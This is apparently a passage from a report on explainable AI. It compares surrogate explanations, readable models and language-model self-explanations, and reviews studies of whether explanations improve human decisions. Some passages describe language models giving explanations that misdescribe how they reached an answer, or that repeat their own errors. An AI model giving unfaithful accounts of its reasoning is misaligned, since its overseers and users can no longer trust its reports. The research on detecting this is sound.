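| Effect on accuracy | From a small gain to a loss of several points | None | None, if the explanation follows the answer | Often small for tables, sometimes large |
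| Computing cost per explanation | Very low after training | Usually hundreds or thousands of queries | One reply | Almost none |
| What it can express | Concepts or sentences like those in the training data | Effects of the features an analyst has defined | Anything that fits into words | The whole decision rule |
| Independent of the target? | No | Yes, but it depends on the analyst's assumptions | No | The rule itself makes the decision |

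### Access

A journalist or a regulator can use model induction on any system that answers their queries. A bank can make this very difficult by accepting only one application per customer. The answers may also lack information an analyst needs. For example, SHAP requires a numerical output, but some developers of closed language models don't release the probabilities of their models' answers. An analyst then has to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times.

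Only someone who controls the target's design or training can build an explanation into it, and a concept bottleneck usually also requires people to label its concepts. Asking the target for its reasons doesn't require that control or a series of queries, but the target has to be a language model, so this approach can't be used on a network that outputs only a credit score.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

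Model induction can't make the target less accurate, because it leaves the target unchanged. The same is true of asking a language model about an answer it has already given. Accuracy can fall only when developers alter or replace the target.

DARPA assumed that more explainable systems usually perform worse. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a "notional" graph in which deep learning had the best performance and the worst explainability, while decision trees had the reverse. Rudin objects that the graph has no units and no data behind it. She also doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

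By the time the programme ended in 2021, DARPA had evidence that explainability can sometimes improve performance. Training a network to explain itself adds supervision, through extra training data or loss functions, which can help it learn better representations. The programme's managers did not expect this in every case. Concept bottlenecks did not reduce accuracy on knee x-rays but reduced it by several percentage points on bird photographs.

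*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains why requiring a readable model may or may not reduce accuracy. It treats readability as a restriction on the models that a learning algorithm may choose from. The best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but an algorithm with limited data rarely finds the best model. Suppose the best unrestricted model has an error of 10%, and limited data adds 5 percentage points to the error of the model the algorithm finds. If the best readable model has an error of 12%, but limited data adds only 2 points because there are fewer models to choose from, the algorithm finds a readable model with an error of 14%, compared with 15% for the unrestricted one.

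### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions partly because, she says, simple and complex models often show no significant difference in accuracy once the data has been carefully prepared. This claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with naturally meaningful columns, such as age or income.

One of Rudin's examples is the three-rule model that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complex machine learning because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would apparently be readable if its owner published it.

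Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Reprocessing the data then improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with meaningful features.

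Rudin also argues that a black box with an explanation gives people more opportunities to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to adjust for it without knowing how the score works. If a decision looks wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explainer.

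She accepts that readable models can be expensive to build. The algorithm behind the three-rule model minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm took less than a minute on the Florida data. Building such a model also takes expertise that many organisations lack. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high, because a flawed model then costs more than an analyst's time.

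She suggests two rules for such decisions. One would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems a good place to start, because it would show case by case whether a trade-off exists.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since a completely faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly argue that a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is strong against using a surrogate to describe a whole model, but weaker against a narrow claim about one decision. For example, "The bank would have approved you if you had never defaulted" can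 be exactly true, and one query to the model can check it, though it reveals little about other applicants.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximate explanation can still improve a doctor's functional understanding of a system. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate this kind of understanding with someone who knows that a switch turns on a light bulb but knows nothing about electrical circuits. Similarly, a doctor who can predict how a different test result would change the system's output knows something useful about the system. This answers the objection that approximations are useless. But a readable model could give the doctor the same understanding and more, so the case for using a black box still depends on it being more accurate.

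Sokol and Flach agree with Rudin that accuracy and transparency do not inherently conflict. However, they distinguish transparency from understanding, using decision trees of different sizes as an example. A person can follow any one path through a tree with thousands of questions and still not understand the whole tree.

### Recent comparisons on tables

Recent evidence largely supports Rudin on accuracy, provided that the readable model is a modern one. Many of the best are generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Newer versions also include terms for pairs of features:

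score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The pair terms can represent interactions, such as the one between income and past default in the small loan model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found no statistically significant average difference between the two kinds of model.

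The strongest black-box models for tabular data are now foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and can make predictions about a new one without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares them with readable models on four collections of classification datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of selected models.

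| Model | Readable? | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | No | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost, a large set of decision trees | No | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ | Partly | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | Yes | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

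The explainable boosting machine came within a percentage point of CatBoost on three of the four collections, but it was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the foundation model. Logistic regression was far behind both. These results show that a simple formula is often a poor substitute when no expert has prepared the data for the task. They don't refute Rudin, who was writing about data that an expert has prepared. The experiments used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the gaps could be different for a bank with millions of records.

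TICL³, the researchers' own model, resembles a LIME surrogate that makes the decision itself. It fits one weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset, then corrects it for each applicant using similar people in the training data. The corrected sum produces the decision, so its coefficients accurately describe how the model computes the score. But the foundation model determines which people count as similar, and the coefficients don't show how. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still affect the result.

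A bank may have to try several readable models. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.358 on one dataset, while an ordinary decision tree scored 0.932 and the best black box scored 0.974. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so nobody can reliably choose the best one in advance.

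Readable models may also cope better with unfamiliar data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on 300 datasets. On 40 datasets, they also left one region of the data out of training and tested the model on that region. Its performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading black box. However, the model includes a term for every pair of features, so 30 features produce 435 such terms, more than most people could take in.

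Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a high-stakes decision. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of predicting which Danish students would complete their degrees. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gave a student who graduated a higher rank than one who didn't 69.6% of the time. Logistic regression did so 68.5% of the time, an older kind of neural network 67.4%, and a ranking based on average school grades and degree programme 64.6%. Most of the improvement over that last ranking came from using any machine-learning model at all, but logistic regression, the readable model, still scored about a point lower than the transformer.

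None of these comparisons covers free text or images, where no readable model comes close to replacing a modern language model.

### The cost of one explanation

The amount of computation model induction requires depends mainly on the number of queries. Exact Shapley values are the extreme case because they require an output for every subset of the features. Each of n features is either in a subset or not, so there are 2ⁿ subsets. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that an analyst who stores the outputs and reuses them for every feature needs no more than 2ⁿ outputs.

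With 20 features, explaining one refusal would take 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, queries. At a hundredth of a second per query, that would take almost three hours. Ten more features multiply the work by 1,024, so an applicant with 30 features would wait about four months. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Sampling makes the calculation practical. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) estimated SHAP values for language models that classified loans using 21 features. Each explanation took about 440 calls to the model, while an exact calculation would need all 2,097,152 combinations of features. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) sampled 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of 100 features for each question. That was enough to detect the largest effects, but it still took 57,000 calls per model for 285 questions. *Do VLMs Answer Without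 Looking?* (2026) reports that when a model processes both images and text, an accurate estimate can need thousands of queries for a single input.

A written self-explanation needs only one reply from the model, which can also include the answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared such explanations with LIME, whose standard software makes 5,000 queries to explain one sentence. The two did about equally well on tests of faithfulness, but no method clearly won, so the tests may not have been good at separating accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

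Built-in explanations also take little time to produce once the model exists. In the experiments by Eisenberg and colleagues, TICL³ took 27 milliseconds to make and explain a prediction. Explaining the same model took LIME 14.6 seconds and Kernel SHAP 53.7 seconds. A bank can get the same speed from an explainer such as FastSHAP, a neural network trained to predict Shapley values directly, but it would then be relying on a second black box to explain the first. Explainers of this type took 41 to 105 seconds to set up for each dataset, so even the slowest would take less total time than LIME by the eighth explanation.

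Most of the work required for a readable model comes during training. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep a model's structure small took significantly longer to train, and they call this extra time an "interpretability tax".

### Range of expression and independence

A language model's explanation can include reasons that a surrogate's can't. It might mention that an applicant's payslip contradicts their tax return, whereas a surrogate can refer only to features that the analyst has defined. Some explanations are even more limited. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a photograph that a network used as evidence, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical, so they don't reveal why the network preferred one label to the other.

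A self-explanation can use ordinary language freely, but it isn't independent of the system it explains. If a language model misreads an income of £30,000 as £3,000, it will probably refuse the loan and give low income as the reason, repeating the error instead of exposing it. More generally, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the model's training data and tendencies influence both the decision and the explanation. The company that trains the model may also have a commercial interest in explanations that sound fair and lawful.

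A surrogate doesn't share the target's misreadings or its training, and someone with no connection to the bank can fit it. But it depends on the analyst's choice of features, altered inputs and type of model, which Sokol and Flach stress must suit the case. An analyst who leaves postcodes out of the surrogate will never find that postcodes mattered, and may attribute their effect to income. Self-explanations and surrogates tend to fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use one to check the other.

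### Checking a stated reason

Suppose a language model says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. An analyst can test this explanation by resubmitting the application with a higher income and everything else unchanged. The analyst should do this in a new conversation, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends, because the earlier decision could otherwise influence the new one.

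If the model now approves the loan, income affected the decision, though it may not have been the only factor or the most important one. If the model still refuses, income may have been part of the reason anyway. In the small loan model, an applicant with a low income and a past default scores 0.1. A high income alone would raise the score to 0.3, and a clean record alone to 0.2, both below the cut-off of 0.5. Together they would raise it to 0.8. Neither change alone reverses the refusal, so the analyst also needs to test them together.

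Asking the model for a counterfactual produces a more precise claim, such as "I would have approved the loan at an income of £200,000". One query can confirm this, but the model might also have approved the loan at £45,000. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures how small the change is as well as whether it reverses the decision. If there is a single threshold, the analyst can find it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. For a threshold between £30,000 and £200,000, eight queries are enough to find it to the nearest £1,000. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' counterfactuals can be highly faithful but that each one needs checking.

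These checks can't find a factor that the explanation leaves out. To find one, the analyst has to change something the model didn't mention. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of a model judging whether a character called Jordan was being generous or taking credit for something. If adding the word "secretly" changes the judgement, a faithful explanation should mention that word. This extends the planted-cue test to ordinary details of the input. An application with 20 fields needs 20 queries to change each field once, and another 190 to change every pair. A free-text application has no fixed list of fields, so an analyst can easily miss the detail that mattered.

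An answer can also change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models can give different answers to the same prompt and that removing a comma can change the output. The analyst should therefore submit both versions several times, along with a third that has only a trivial edit. If the model refuses the original 18 times out of 20, the version without a comma 17 times and the version with a higher income 3 times, income almost certainly made a difference.

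Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested faithfulness with checks that only require querying the model. They found that it varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task. A bank therefore couldn't rely on results from another model or task, and would have to test its own model on its own applications.

An analyst can also compare the stated reasons with SHAP values, as *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* did for loans. Agreement is some evidence for both, because they have different sources of error. If they disagree, the analyst has to test the disputed feature directly to find out which is wrong.

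Even an explanation that passes all these checks may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In an example from *NeuroFaith* (2025), a model has to name the father of Carol Chomsky, and then the father of her spouse. The answer changes and the new explanation mentions the spouse, so the explanation passes the check. It would also pass a comparison of the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Yet it does not match the model's internal computation. Finding such a mismatch requires access to the model's internal activity.

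## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

An analyst who doubts an explanation can run more queries, but a loan officer who receives a recommendation and an explanation usually has to decide without doing so. Much of the work on explainable AI, including DARPA's programme, assumes that explanations will help users tell good recommendations from bad ones. On average across many experiments, adding explanations to the same advice has done little to improve users' decisions.

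### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow it or not:

| | Officer follows it | Officer doesn't follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured these outcomes. It favours defining appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference. This is a stricter standard for the officer than the table's. According to the table, someone who follows every recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time relies on it appropriately in 90% of cases, even though they haven't distinguished good advice from bad.

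The table also ignores what the officer would have decided without any advice. Suppose the officer had already decided to refuse a good applicant, and the system then wrongly recommends a refusal. The table counts this as overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore asked people for a decision before the advice and another one after it. They used two measures from earlier work:

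relative AI reliance = wrong decisions switched to right advice / all wrong decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right decisions that met wrong advice

For example, an officer is initially wrong on 40 applications for which the advice is right. The officer switches to the advice on 28 of them, so the relative AI reliance is 0.70. The officer is initially right on another 10 applications for which the advice is wrong, and keeps the original decision on 6 of them, so the relative self-reliance is 0.60. A good explanation should raise at least one of these figures without lowering the other.

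### More trust without better judgement

An explanation can increase people's trust in right and wrong advice by the same amount. Suppose a bank's system gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, officers follow 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
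| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The gap between the first two rows is 20 points in both columns, so the officers judge the system's reliability no better than before. Overreliance has gone up, yet the officers make six more correct decisions because the system is usually right. They would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation without reading anything.

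If p is the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that officers follow, and b the share of wrong ones that they follow, then for a choice between two options

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

When explanations raise both a and b by an amount d, accuracy changes by d·(2p − 1), which is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in the example. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanations would leave accuracy unchanged, and if it were right less often than that, they would lower accuracy. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have learned when to trust a system, unless the researchers also report how often people followed its wrong advice.

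### Stated trust and observed reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system or how well they understand it. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour an experimenter can observe. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Someone may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice.

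People's preferences can also be a poor guide to which explanations improve their decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations that show which features mattered with explanations that show similar examples. According to Casolin and colleagues, participants often said that the feature explanations were easier to use and interpret, but made more accurate decisions with the examples.

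In an experiment by Casolin and colleagues, explanations that included examples seemed to make an AI system's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its incorrect recommendations.

### What to compare an explanation with

Experimenters can isolate the effect of an explanation by comparing people who receive advice with an explanation to people who receive the same advice without one. Comparing the first group to people who receive no help can't isolate that effect, because the advice alone might have produced the whole improvement.

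*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles. It expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.60 means a difference of 9 percentage points.

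Advice with explanations had an effect of 0.59 on users' decisions compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79), and 0.07 compared with the same kind of advice alone (−0.15 to 0.30). The second estimate came from only 999 observations, so it was compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm, but it gave no reason to attribute the large effect in the first comparison to the explanations.

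Another weakness of many earlier studies is that the AI would have done better without the person. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in all eight studies they reviewed, on tasks such as detecting fake hotel reviews and predicting loan defaults. The researchers who ran those studies had generally concluded that explanations helped people.

One of the eight, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018), treated interpretability as something that can't be measured directly. The study varied two things that might affect it: the number of features a model used and whether people could see its internals. It then measured whether people could simulate the model's predictions, how far they deviated from those predictions and whether they noticed the model's errors. In the house-price results that Bansal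 and colleagues cite, people's average error was $331,000 without help and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's own error was $200,000. By departing from the model's predictions, people lost about a quarter of the improvement it offered.

When a system is this much better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their results. In the formula above, p is high and 2p − 1 is close to 1. Better results on such a task therefore don't show whether an explanation improved users' judgement or merely persuaded them.

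### The pooled evidence

The best estimate of what explanations add comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). This meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. It includes only experiments in which each person received one kind of support, so practice under one condition could not improve results under another. Performance was measured as the share of correct decisions.

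The comparison with no help involved about 4,589 participants, and the one with advice alone involved 7,706. The table gives the effects as standardised mean differences.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained advice and no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice and advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
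| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – all studies except those at high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Explanations improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone, which is statistically significant but tiny. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is about 1.4 points, or between one and two extra correct decisions in every hundred.

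Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for instance, the researchers left out participants after assigning them to groups or did not explain how they assigned them. The effect grew with the risk, from 0.05 in the 17 low-risk studies to 0.11 in the 12 studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the 4 high-risk ones, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and the interval just includes zero.

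The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance. This slightly overstates the result, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a moderate advantage or disadvantage. It is safer to say that nobody has shown one type to be generally better than the others.

Much of the variation between individual results comes from five of the 68 estimates. Leaving those out barely changes the average, which becomes 0.10. The analysis excludes tasks with a numerical answer, such as pricing a house, and experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding. Most of the explanations came from methods that researchers apply to a finished model, so the results apply more to model induction than to explanations that a model writes itself.

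An effect this small is also hard to detect. By the standard calculation, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a true effect of 0.09 at the usual 5% significance level. None of the experiments described below was that large, so finding no difference in any one of them doesn't rule out a small benefit.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and compared experiments with and without explanations:

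| | With explanations | Without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Neither difference was significant. This is weaker evidence than Haag's second comparison, because the two columns come largely from different experiments, which may have used different tasks, systems or participants. Still, if explanations had a large benefit, it would probably have shown up in 370 results.

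Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how good the person and the AI each are at the task. They describe experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust advice about it. If so, a loan officer's experience of lending may matter more than the explanation.

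In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI. In contrast to their earlier analysis, they found that people gained more from working with an AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

That result is notable because most of the older experiments used simpler systems. But the gain is relative to people working alone, and the comparison is again between different experiments. The researchers also tested many other characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. A plausible reason for the difference is that a language model's explanation often includes something that helps with the task itself, such as a relevant fact or argument, while a list of feature weights seldom does.

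### When people and the AI are equally good

To avoid the weakness they had found in earlier work, Bansal and colleagues chose questions for their own experiment on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so that blindly following it was unlikely to be the best strategy. The experiment had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

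The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave short written arguments for the LSAT answers. Some explanations covered only the recommended answer, and others also covered the runner-up.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, with little net change. The baseline was demanding because it included a confidence score as well as the advice, but this seems fair, since a confidence score is much easier to provide than an explanation.

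The same pattern has appeared with language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that varied in persuasiveness. People relied more on the AI's predictions with explanations, but reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones. Average accuracy did not improve, although greater reliance on a fairly accurate AI might have been expected to help. Persuasive explanations also made people slower and their response times more variable. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations increased reliance on language models' answers, including incorrect ones.

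Experiments disagree more about examples. Chen and colleagues used cases on which the AI was 62.5% accurate. On both tasks, people who saw similar examples did better than people alone or the AI alone, because they followed correct advice more often without losing accuracy when the advice was wrong. Feature explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, people who saw them did worse than people with no AI.

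But in a study of 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that explanations using features, examples or both did not improve any measure of reliance compared with advice alone. They also found that examples increased reliance on wrong advice, which is almost the reverse of what Chen and colleagues reported. This difference helps explain why Haag found no consistent advantage for any type of explanation.

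### Longer explanations raise confidence

An officer may judge an explanation by its length or other features unrelated to whether the advice is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 participants and three language models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

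Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Participants could not see the probability that the model assigned to the answer. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal probabilities and measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two sets of probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

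In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations left much of it out.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with opening wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, although the answer was no more likely to be correct. This did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose for both. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so the problem lay partly in how the models wrote.

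This experiment measured people's judgements about the answers. It shows that a superficial feature of an explanation can change how reliable people think a model is. Because no group saw an answer without an explanation, it does not show how much an explanation adds to advice alone.

### Advice first, explanation second

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effects of advice and explanation by presenting them one after the other. In their first study, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by identifying the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Participants answered each puzzle three times, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. They rated their confidence each time and earned money for correct answers.

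| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points, with little change in confidence. The explanation had little effect on accuracy (p = 0.960) but significantly raised confidence (p = 0.010). If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that only the explanation helped.

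The explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes either. In the 206 trials where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

The study was small, and its design may have made explanations look less useful than they are. Participants had already answered the puzzle twice before they saw an explanation, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The researchers' second study did not have this problem. It divided 100 students into five groups, and each student answered ten puzzles once. The groups with AI help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the group without help. No form of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

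The third study is an exception. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. They divided the students into four groups and gave each group a different kind of support.

| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
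| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A general increase in trust can't explain this, because it would have reduced the number of corrections. These readers were also more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions.

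The result needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people and each person answered only ten questions. It also differs from Bansal and colleagues' earlier LSAT study, which found no significant benefit from explanations. The newer explanations may have been better. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four possible answers, so a reader may have found a good argument against the one it recommended. The explanations could be useful in this way even if they did not describe how ChatGPT-5 had chosen its answer. The study did not test whether they did. Readers still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

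### Self-explanations compared with inferred ones

Very few experiments test whether a model's own explanations help people make better decisions than explanations inferred from its behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* compared a model's own explanations with LIME, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compared them with SHAP values. The comparisons tested faithfulness and agreement, but not whether the explanations improved people's decisions.

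The puzzle studies by Cohen and colleagues come closest. In the second, 20 people saw answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its own written explanations. Another 20 saw answers from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. To make a heatmap, the researchers covered one small square of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's score for its answer changed. Like LIME, this method relies only on inputs and outputs, but it doesn't fit a surrogate.

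The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and neither did significantly better than people who saw only an answer. But the explanations described different models, and the researchers had chosen each group's ten puzzles separately so that the model explained to that group would get six right. Differences between the models or the puzzles could have hidden a real difference between the explanations or created an apparent one. With 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, ten times Haag's estimate for explanations in general.

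A direct test would give loan officers the same applications and the same recommendations from one language model. Researchers would randomly assign each officer to see the model's own explanations, explanations from a surrogate model, or none. They would then count how often each group followed correct recommendations and how often it followed incorrect ones.

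## When explanations help users notice errors

Explanations do little on average to improve people's decisions, but that average combines experiments run under very different conditions. Researchers have proposed several conditions under which explanations might help people notice a system's mistakes. One is that people learn how earlier recommendations turned out. Another, with better experimental support, is that the explanation makes checking an answer much easier than working it out.

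### Feedback on outcomes

A loan officer who learns whether each borrower repaid might notice that the system is often wrong when it cites a recent change of job, and start to overrule it in those cases. Without that information, the officer cannot discover which explanations tend to accompany bad advice.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, which left people little opportunity to learn.

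Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI team with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a g of −0.31 means the team is almost 5 points less accurate than the better of the two. The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals.

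| | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without AI explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

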